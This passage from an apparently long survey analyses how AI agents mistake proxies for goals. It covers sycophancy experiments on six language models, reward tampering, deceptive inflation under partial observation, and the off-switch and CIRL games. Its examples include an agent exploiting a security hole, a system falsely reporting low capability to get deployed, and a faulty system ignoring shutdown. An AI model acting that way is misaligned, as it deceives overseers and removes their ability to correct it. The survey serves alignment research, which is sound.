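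Exploration affects these two agents differently. Suppose each explores by giving an honest reply 5% of the time. After 400 replies, it has been honest about 20 times and received approval for about 16 of those replies. The agent with separate estimates now puts the value of honesty at nearly 0.8 and switches. The restricted agent has seen the same 16 approvals, but they are a small share of its data, and it still expects honesty to earn just 0.42. At these approval rates, it would have to be honest more than 25% of the time to escape the trap.

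An exploring agent could also notice that something was wrong, because it predicts 42% approval for honest replies but gets 80%. The agents in this model don't check their predictions. Bobu and colleagues' robot did something similar to this check, treating its list of hypotheses as possibly wrong when a person's behaviour fitted none of them.

### Experiments with six language models

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user said something false, such as "I think the earth is flat, right?", and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. It then received a score of 1 or 0, drawn at random with probability p_S or p_H. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to maximise this "User Satisfaction Score" and to check its history for what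 had actually been rewarded.

Xu and colleagues tested a 10 × 10 grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. The models' weights didn't change. At each step, they showed the model its ten most recent choices and scores, which they treat as its belief. They measured how often it agreed and how often it switched in the last fifth of each run. This experiment and a second one on deception came to over 30,000 runs and 1.5 million interactions.

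The results resemble the four regions. When honesty had a high approval rate and agreement a low one, the median rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models. When the rates were reversed, the models agreed almost every time. When both rates were high, results varied widely and models often got locked into agreement. When both were low, the models switched most often.

Xu and colleagues conclude that their results confirm their theory and rule out explanations based on agents with correct models, but the evidence is weaker than that. An agent that knew both rates would behave the same way in the first two regions. It would also produce a wide spread of results where both rates are high, because agreement earns more at about half of those grid points and honesty earns more at the rest. The informative cases are the points in that region where honesty earns more. Lock-in to agreement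 there counts against a perfectly informed agent, but not against one that is still learning.

Language models are often poor at exploring. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) studied bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, and found signs that language models can get stuck permanently on a worse option. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on such tasks had lower regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option), but were more likely than the untrained model to abandon the best option permanently. Neither result depends on the model confusing honesty with agreement.

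This can easily happen to a greedy agent, which tries each option once and then always picks the one with the best average so far. Suppose it keeps separate averages for agreeing and honest replies, which are approved 60% and 80% of the time, respectively. There is a 12% chance that its first agreeing reply is approved and its first honest reply is not. The average for honesty then stays at zero while the average for agreement stays above zero, so the agent never tries honesty again.

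An even simpler rule reproduces all four regions: keep taking the same action as long as it succeeds more than half the time, and otherwise switch. An agent that follows this rule doesn't need any beliefs about the action it isn't taking.

The experiment therefore matches the theory's predictions without testing its mechanism. Xu and colleagues neither set nor measured what the models believed about approval. They assumed that pre-training and instruction tuning had already taught the models to treat user satisfaction as agreement. A more direct test would show a model a run of agreeing replies and ask how often users would approve a correction. If the model assumed a trade-off, its forecast for corrections should fall by one percentage point for each point that approval for agreement rises. Another test would use an invented history of eight agreeing replies, six of them approved, and two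 honest replies, both approved. An agent that assumes a trade-off would count the six approved agreeing replies in favor of agreement and the other four replies in favor of correction, so it would agree with the user. A greedy agent that averages approval separately for each kind of reply would compare 75% for agreement with 100% for honesty and correct the user.

### Choosing the agent's beliefs in advance

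If an agent's behaviour depends on what it can believe, designers might try to control its possible beliefs instead of its rewards. Xu and colleagues call this subjective model engineering. They want to make an agent unable to hold the beliefs that would justify unsafe behaviour.

The paper's main example is an agent that can either report a security hole for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it. Exploiting it earns 100 points if the agent gets away with it and loses 100 if it doesn't, so exploiting is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The agent estimates that chance from experience, but its estimate must stay within a fixed range. If the whole range is below 45%, the agent keeps exploiting the hole however often it is caught, because even its most pessimistic estimate favors exploiting. If the whole range is above 45%, it always reports the hole. If the range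 includes values on both sides, the agent can stay honest, but only while it expects to be caught. As long as it never tries deception, it gets no evidence that would correct a more optimistic belief.

The second experiment described such ranges to the six models in the prompt. One prompt put the risk of being caught under 10% and described the model as rarely updating this belief, even after failures. With that prompt, models chose the exploit nearly every time, even when the simulated system always caught them. With a prompt that put the risk above 90%, they almost never chose it, even when there was no risk. This mainly shows that models follow instructions about what to believe, though Xu and colleagues take it as support for engineering an agent's beliefs. A model told that it rarely learns from failures may ignore them even if it could learn from them.

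They suggest three ways to restrict beliefs in real systems, but haven't tried any of them. Designers could add a separate risk-assessment module that can't report a risk below some minimum, include more examples of failure and caution in the pre-training data, or find and disable the internal circuits that represent the relevant belief.

Even a modest lean in the agent's starting beliefs can greatly change how often it gets stuck on a mistaken one. In the sycophancy example, an agent that starts with no votes either way gets stuck on agreement in 23% of runs. With five extra votes for agreement, it gets stuck in about 90% of runs, and with five extra votes for honesty, in about one run in 4,500. The lean towards honesty doesn't rule out any belief, so the agent could still learn that users dislike correction if they did.

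Forbidding a belief is riskier, because designers have to know in advance that it is wrong. They may reasonably assume that about "nobody will catch me", but it is much harder to know which beliefs about what an overseer wants are wrong. The support desk's designers could forbid the idea that the manager wants a short queue only if they had thought of that misreading, and on some days he may want one. An agent that can't represent the truth usually needs more hypotheses. In the sycophancy model, if the two approval rates could vary separately, a little exploration could correct the agent without anyone deciding beforehand what it should conclude.

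### What the model leaves out

The agent in the sycophancy model is a literal optimiser that wants approval. It has a mistaken belief about which replies users approve, but no belief about what users want. It would become honest if told that users approve 80% of honest replies, but not if told only that they care about the truth. If users approved only 50% of honest replies, it would keep agreeing with them even if it understood its feedback perfectly.

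A small change turns it into a mistaken agent. Let θ describe how likely the overseer is to want agreement, and let the agent learn θ from approval as before and do whatever it thinks the overseer wants. The formula for θ* and the table stay the same, but the false trade-off becomes an error in reward inference. The agent now agrees because it thinks this is helpful, and a convincing explanation of the true goal would change its behaviour.

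This still doesn't corrupt the proxy. Suppose the overseer wants truthful replies (G) and uses approval as the measure (M). When the agent settles into constant agreement, the overseer gets no truthful replies and an approval rate of 60%. But the relationship between truth and approval hasn't changed. If users received some honest replies, they would still approve 80% of them, because p_S and p_H are constants that the agent can't affect.

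A model of proxy corruption would have to let the agent's behaviour change those rates. For instance, users who hear only agreement might get used to it and start to resent correction. If p_H fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while p_S stayed at 0.6, users would approve of false replies more often than true ones. However much the agent then explored, the feedback would reward it for continuing to agree.

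## When does the agent's action change the feedback itself?

An agent can affect its feedback by choosing whom to ask, changing what its overseer sees, altering the system that turns observations into a score, or changing the overseer's mind. Researchers have modelled each of these, mostly to find out when an agent would have a reason to interfere. Few of the models include an agent that interferes by mistake.

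### Choosing an adviser

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while they pursue it. The agent's history h is the full record of its actions and observations. A learning process is a rule that gives each history a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h). The agent tries to score well on whichever reward function the rule ends up selecting.

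In the running example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who has settled on banking earns 10 points, and one who has settled on medicine earns 1.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on the environment. There has to be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that links each possible environment μ to a goal, such that

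P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the environments. The agent's actions then affect how much it finds out about μ, but not which goal is right in μ.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy can't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might learn.

The child's process can have both properties, one or neither, depending on the parents.

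| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of learning "banker" from the mother | From the father | Learning process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, but on either career with equal chance | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

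Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian who is learning a fixed fact can't expect the evidence to shift her beliefs toward a particular answer, wherever she looks for it. The coin-toss row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, while one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. A fixed rule would have to make each of them the one right goal for this family, which is impossible.

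An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black. The agent's goal is normally to win for that side, but before the toss it can choose to swap the goals without swapping the sides. The chance that its goal is a win for white stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

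Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards if the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart may need strange goals. In the coin-toss case, it assigns "one and a half times banking minus half of medicine" to families where both parents say "banker". Since both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, an observer can't tell from that behaviour alone whether the agent is discovering a goal or choosing one.

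### Paying to learn the easier goal

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 points and asking the father is worth 1. Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet this choice is worse under both goals, since asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 if the right career is banker, and 1 instead of 0 if it is doctor. The child gives up a point under either goal to end up with the goal that is easier to satisfy.

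Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. Every riggable process leads to such a loss under at least one relabelling of its reward functions, though not necessarily under the original labels.

Agents also trained in a small grid where each step cost 0.1 points and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, its rule treated the two goals as equally likely, so it calculated that going straight for the banker's money was worth 4.9 points. The true score for this was −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points, but its true average was 2.45.

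One remedy is to define the goal as whatever the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy, so that its actual actions can't change the goal. With "go to the mother" as the default, the agent averaged 5.0 points in the independent case. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out manipulation therefore have to decide a lot in advance, when they know least about what the agent will misunderstand.

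The child assigns probabilities to goals, but within the model these can't be mistaken, because the agent knows all the relevant probabilities and the rule determines what counts as the learned goal. The agent that refuses to ask isn't confused about what its parents would say. The model also has no separate measure M whose connection with G could weaken.

### Where tampering can enter

To analyse interference, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that include an agent's choices. Squares are decisions, diamonds are what the agent optimises, and circles are everything else. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.

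An agent can have an instrumental goal to cause an event only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through the event, to a diamond. Such a path doesn't prove that the goal exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one, which computes the reward the agent receives. The intended reward corresponds to G, and the received reward to M. An agent can break the connection between the two in several places.

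- *The reward function.* The agent changes the program that computes the reward.
- *The feedback that trains it.* The agent influences the data from which people build or update the reward function. Everitt and colleagues count this as a form of reward-function tampering, because the implemented function changes too.
- *The inputs.* The reward function stays the same, but the agent changes how its observations relate to the world, so it scores a false picture.

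Reward tampering does not include merely exploiting a flaw in the reward function, for example by reaching a state that the designers accidentally gave a high reward.

The support-desk agent tampered with inputs by this definition, since it changed how closed tickets relate to solved problems. But it had no instrumental goal to do so. Its goal was a short queue, and a correct diagram would have no path from the dashboard's accuracy to the queue's length, so it would show no incentive to corrupt the measure. Everitt and colleagues leave such side effects to future work.

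In one toy world, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its current function will always guide it has no reason to avoid the correction, and ends up collecting diamonds. A *direct learning* agent treats the intended reward as unknown and the user's data as evidence about it, so it visits the user as soon as it can.

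The direct learning agent is the one that resembles a mistaken agent, because it holds a belief about what its overseer wants. Under certain assumptions, its only instrumental goal regarding feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. This is reassuring only if the agent is right about which feedback is informative. As in other reward inference, that depends on a model of how people's feedback reflects their goals. The designer has to supply this model, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the model from data. Everitt and colleagues note that if the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

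The same error could plausibly lead an agent to make feedback worse while trying to improve it. Suppose the support-desk agent can schedule the manager's ratings for the day a ticket closes or for two weeks later. It assumes that same-day ratings are 90% accurate, because the details are fresh, and that later ones are 70% accurate. But nobody knows on the first day whether a fix will hold, so same-day ratings are no better than chance, while later ones are 90% accurate. The agent chooses same-day ratings to learn more, but it learns nothing from them and still treats them as 90% accurate.

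### Raters who see part of the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train an AI system on people's comparisons, assumes the raters see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what follows when they don't.

In their model, a sequence of events s has a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s) and forms a belief B about what happened. A learner that ignores this infers

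G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

which is how good the events look. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs instead of the highest average G.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the rater overestimates it more than the reference policy and it looks better overall. It shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates it less than the reference policy but its true value is lower. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

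The support desk example can show both. Suppose an attempt to solve a ticket succeeds 80% of the time. A solved ticket is worth 10 points and an unsolved one is worth nothing. A failed attempt leads to a complaint that the manager sees. The agent can also write a detailed report, which proves what it did but takes working time worth 2 points. If the agent closes a ticket without trying to solve it, the customer gives up and the manager sees no complaint. When the manager sees neither a complaint nor a report, he believes with probability p that the problem was solved, and otherwise that nobody tried.

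| What the agent does | True value | How it looks at p = 0.9 | How it looks at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tries, without a report | 8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Tries and writes a report | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Closes without trying | 0 | 9 | 5 |

A trusting manager trains the agent to close tickets without trying to solve the problem, while a sceptical one trains it to write reports that aren't worth the time they take. Neither trains it to solve the problem and move on, which would be best.

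Lang and colleagues prove that this holds generally, as long as the same events always look the same to the rater. If a policy looks best but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation or overjustification compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals the rater's average overestimation of it minus the rater's average underestimation. This amount is larger for the best-looking policy, because it looks better than the best policy but is worse. So the rater must either overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

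The labels don't always match their everyday meanings. At p = 0.9, closing without trying also counts as overjustification, because the manager slightly undervalued honest attempts and the agent no longer makes any for the manager to undervalue. One of Lang and colleagues' experiments also meets both definitions.

In this model, the agent corrupts the proxy by changing what silence means. Silence was a sign of success while staff tried to solve every ticket, but once the agent closes tickets without trying, it means that nobody did anything. The manager's belief p doesn't change with the agent's behaviour, so he still takes silence as a sign of success. If he reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, its work would on average look as good as it is.

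The trained policy, however, doesn't need any belief about what the manager wants. "Deceptive" describes the policy's effect on the rater, whether or not the agent understands that effect. In this model, it is the rater who has the mistaken belief.

A learner that knew what its raters see and believe could recover the true values only up to a constant and any remaining ambiguity. At p = 0.9, the manager's reaction to silence reveals 0.9 times the value of a solved ticket plus 0.1 times the value of an untouched one. Values of 10 and 0 give 9, and so do values of 0 and 90, but an agent that inferred the second pair would never solve anything. Extra structure sometimes removes the ambiguity. If the learner knows that a report lowers the value by the same amount whether or not the attempt succeeds, it can find that amount by comparing complaints with and without a report. It can then work out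 the value of a solved ticket, and from that the value of an untouched one.

When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the learner's model of the rater's belief cause only small errors in the values it infers. A learner that knew the rater's belief found the best policy in three of four small test cases where standard training failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the goal was still ambiguous under their theory in that case.

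### When evaluation or the overseer changes

Lang's raters always see the same part of what happens. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, distinguish a "Goodhart regime", where the agent shifts effort towards the qualities that a fixed evaluation covers, from a "Campbell regime", where the agent's outputs become harder to assess as it grows more capable, and the evaluation covers less.

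They prove results about the first regime but only conjecture that agents switch to the second above some level of capability. The conjecture assumes, among other things, that evaluators become less able to follow an agent's work as it gets more complex. That is plausible for long chains of actions, but a more capable agent might also explain its work better.

In this model, the agent gives an evaluated quality i a weight of λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i, where r_i is the evaluator's weight, w_i is the overseer's true weight and λ is how strongly evaluation drives the agent. An unevaluated quality gets only (1 − λ)w_i. When λ is 0, the agent divides its effort perfectly, because it knows the overseer's goal exactly to whatever extent it cares about it. A mistaken agent would use estimates in place of w_i, and could neglect important qualities even when λ is 0.

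An agent can also change what its overseer wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the agent's actions affect both the state of the world and how the person evaluates it. In one example, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe in them. The first recommendation scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because Bob is by then a believer. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises the total score, with each recommendation judged by Bob's views at the time, always turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

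Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out uninterested, but locks in those preferences if he starts out as a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find that each either permits questionable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be useful.

Carroll and colleagues' variable for the person's state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it is hard to tell whether G or M has changed. If users who hear only agreement start to resent correction, they may have stopped wanting the truth, or they may still want it but have become worse at recognising it. Only the second case is proxy corruption, but both could have the same mathematical form here, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the form of a problem may not determine which outcome is right.

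### Agents with the wrong diagram

Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) are usually used with the assumption that every agent knows the true diagram and knows that the others know it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Each agent has its own beliefs about which diagrams might be true, what the other agents believe, and so on.

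In one example, a human tests whether an AI system honestly reports its capabilities, which she can also see for herself. She wants to deploy an honest system, and the system wants to be deployed. But the system mistakenly believes she is testing for dangerous capabilities, can't see them directly, and will deploy only a weak system, so it always reports low capability. Its capability is high 10% of the time, and in those cases she notices the false report and refuses to deploy the system. If it had told the truth, she would have deployed it every time.

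Gal and Pfeffer's earlier work on networks of influence diagrams also modelled agents' beliefs about each other, but assumed that these beliefs came from a common prior. That assumption fails here because the AI system assigns the true game a probability of zero in every situation. Under a common prior, the probability of the true game would be an average of those probabilities, so it would also be zero.

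This is one of the few models in which the system's behaviour follows directly from a false belief about what a human values. But the system isn't a mistaken agent in the sense used here, because its goal is to be deployed, not to serve her. She also doesn't rely on a proxy for something she can't observe.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use an agent's own causal model to define what it intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death, because in his own model the pedestrian was somebody else.

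By this test, the support-desk agent intends to shorten the queue, because it would have no reason to close unsolved tickets if the queue were sure to be short anyway. It doesn't intend to spoil the dashboard, because it would still close those tickets if the dashboard were sure to be spoiled anyway. A contractor who earns a bonus for M does intend to raise M.

Intention doesn't always distinguish a mistaken agent from one that is gaming the measure. An agent might switch off ticket reopening because it wrongly thinks the manager wants a better-looking score. It intends to change the measurement but is mistaken about whether he would approve. Ward and colleagues define intention for a single decision, so their model doesn't cover how an action affects what the agent later learns.

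### Comparing the models

| Model | Does the agent hold a belief about the overseer's goal? | Can that belief be wrong? | Does the model represent the link between M and G? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | It has probabilities for several goals | No, because the learning rule defines the goal | No separate measure |
| Everitt and colleagues, standard agent | No | Not applicable | Yes, as received and intended reward |
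| Everitt and colleagues, direct learning | Yes | Yes, though they discuss this without modelling it | Partly, as feedback that depends on the intended reward |
| Lang and colleagues | No, but the rater holds one about events | Not applicable | Yes, through what the rater sees |
| Wang and Huang | No, but it partly follows the true goal | Not applicable | Partly, as the qualities that evaluation covers |
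| Carroll and colleagues | Not explicitly | Not applicable | No, because the goal itself changes |
| Foxabbott and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not in their example |
| Ward and colleagues | It could, as part of its model of the world | Yes | No |

In the sycophancy model, adapted so that the agent infers what users want, the agent's belief can be wrong. The model also has a measure, but the agent's actions don't affect how that measure relates to the goal.

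### What a combined model would need

A model of the whole problem could borrow most of its parts from these. It would need at least the following.

1. The agent tries to serve the overseer, but has only a belief about the true goal, θ. It updates this belief using assumptions about the overseer that may be wrong.
2. The probability of M given G depends on the agent's action a. The agent's own diagram may leave this out.
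3. The overseer sees M instead of G, and continues for some time to interpret M as before. Her reactions are the agent's evidence about θ.

Proxy corruption is then a change in P(G | M, a) as the agent's action a changes. Foxabbott and colleagues' framework seems general enough to give the overseer and the agent different diagrams of this kind, but it would also need repeated rounds in which the agent learns.

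In a toy version of the support desk, the agent is 60% sure that the manager wants a short queue, so it solves the 30 quick tickets out of 100 and closes the rest unsolved. It assumes that he can tell which problems it solved, so it expects him to praise such a week 10% of the time if he wants solutions and 90% of the time if he wants a short queue. In fact he wants solutions but sees only M, and he praises 90% of weeks in which M is above 80% and 10% of the others.

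| Unsolved tickets that customers reopen | M | The manager's likely reaction | Agent's belief that he wants a short queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 44% | Silence | Falls to 14% |
| 10% | 93% | Praise | Rises to 93% |

The agent solves the same 30 problems in both rows. If the manager first reacts while customers are still reopening their tickets, his silence will probably correct the agent. If he first reacts after the instant closures have taught customers to give up, he will probably praise the agent, and a second week of praise would make it 99% sure of its mistaken belief. In that case, the belief has corrupted the proxy, which leads the manager to give feedback that supports the belief.

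An agent that knew the manager sees only M would not become overconfident. With M at 93%, it would expect praise whichever goal he had, so it would learn nothing about his goal from praise. It would remain 60% sure that he wants a short queue, and would keep closing unsolved tickets until it got evidence about his goal that didn't depend on M.

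## Does it help if the agent knows it may be wrong?

An agent that is only 60% sure its manager wants a short queue could ask before closing an unsolved ticket. In several models, the agent has a reason to ask because it treats what people say and do as evidence about a goal it doesn't know.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that it depends on. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Both then act, each sees what the other does, and both receive R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions. The robot learns to serve the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If it sees somebody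 make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for them, not to want coffee itself.

The person gains when the robot learns, so they have a reason to teach it. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9, and if it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by making one of each, which loses 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later.

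Many reward inference methods assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them. This example suggests that experienced users will break that assumption on purpose.

Finding the best pair of strategies is hard in larger games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Their method also drops the assumption that the person is rational. In the game, the robot still knows the distribution θ came from, so the true goal is always among the goals it considers, which isn't guaranteed for the support-desk agent.

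### What is it worth to ask?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person switch it off. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but it isn't sure how much the action is worth to them.

In a support-desk version, closing an unsolved ticket is worth +1 if the manager wants a short queue and −2 if he wants problems solved. Leaving it open is worth 0. An agent that is 60% sure he wants a short queue expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 from closing it. If the agent asks first and the manager knows what he wants, he will allow the closure if he wants a short queue and stop it if he wants problems solved, so asking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

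| Belief that he wants a short queue | Close at once | Ask first | Gain over the best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 93% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, asking is never worse for the agent than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. An agent that is certain the action is worth +1 gains nothing from asking, so it will act without asking if asking has even the slightest downside.

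The possibility of human error has a similar effect. Suppose the manager gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever goal he has. An agent that is 60% sure should ask if e is below 43%. The limit falls to 13% for an agent that is 93% sure and to 2% for one that is 99% sure. An agent that is completely sure shouldn't ask if there is any chance of error. Not asking is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person who communicates preferences to a robot. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

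Designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

All of this assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. Suppose the manager instead approves every closure because M, the share of tickets closed and not reopened, is at 93%. The agent expects asking him to be worth 0.6, but it is then worth −0.2, the same as closing the ticket without asking. The agent can avoid this by asking, "May I close this ticket, although the problem isn't solved?", which tells the manager what he didn't know. But an agent that thinks only the queue matters may not think that fact worth mentioning.

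### Reading an instruction in its context

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind. A robot that knows those settings can work out what the designer had no reason to consider.

Let w̃ be the stated reward and w a candidate for the true one. Each is a list of weights on features such as grass and dirt. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it follows w̃ in the training setting. Then

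P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where β is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated. It shows how well other choices would have served the goal w, so a candidate gets no credit for making all behaviour look good.

The paper's example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests it on a map of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Because the training map has no lava, every φ has a zero for lava, and the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The robot's belief about that weight therefore stays at its prior. A robot that takes the stated reward literally concludes that lava doesn't matter and drives through it.

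A robot that knows lava might be bad would still ignore that uncertainty if it maximised average reward. The researchers instead had the robot sample possible rewards and choose the path that did best under the worst of them. Identifying the worst reward requires a reference point, because otherwise adding a constant to a feature can change which path the robot chooses. In their tests, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference point.

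The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest tests, where the robot could recognise each terrain directly, it reliably avoided the lava that the literal robot entered. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed gave different readings on lava, and one of those readings matched the target's. The robot went to a target that matched on both sensors.

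A harder version of the experiment replaced the terrain labels with 50 numerical measurements and gave the designer no way to refer to lava. Inverse reward design still helped when the reward used those measurements directly. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which hurt the literal robot's performance. The robot using inverse reward design had a harder inference problem because the classified terrain was no longer a linear function of the measurements. It had to find a linear reward that matched the intended behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

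The manager's request to get the queue down is like the stated reward in this example, because it suited either goal as long as the staff shortened the queue by solving problems. Closing an unsolved ticket corresponds to entering the lava. An agent using this method would notice that the request is little evidence of whether the manager wants unsolved tickets closed, and would leave the ticket open or ask.

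This requires the agent to know which situations the manager had in mind and to include "problems solved" among the goals it considers. Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

### When obedience does better than inference

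If the agent can infer what people want, it may decide that an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when it should then disobey. In the paper's model, a person orders an action at each step and the robot chooses whether to obey. The person knows the goal but sometimes gives a poor order.

A robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person sometimes fails to give the best order. The more such mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn the goal.

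This changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still learned the goal and did better than the blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

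A robot that acts on an inferred goal follows an order only if the order is best under at least one goal it considers. Suppose every goal the support-desk agent considers favours fewer open tickets. If the manager orders it to leave a ticket open, the agent dismisses the order as a mistake, even though this is the correction it needs.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the goal from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the ordered action. If it often would not, its list of goals is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others' performance in the long run. The test estimates the goal as the one that makes the observed orders most likely, because a robot using that estimate follows a first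 order whenever any inferring robot would. Such a robot also acts the same way even if it is wrong about how often the person errs, unlike the theoretically optimal robot.

The test would probably not have caught the support-desk agent's mistake in its first weeks. If the manager's only orders are to close solved tickets, a list containing only queue length explains all of them.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. One AI system in ten has a sign error in its reward function that turns the −50 into +54. That system takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it values the action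 at either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1.

In 5% of games, θ = 1 and a faulty system loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of games can add at most 1.9, so the person is better off not playing. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system still expects to earn 54.

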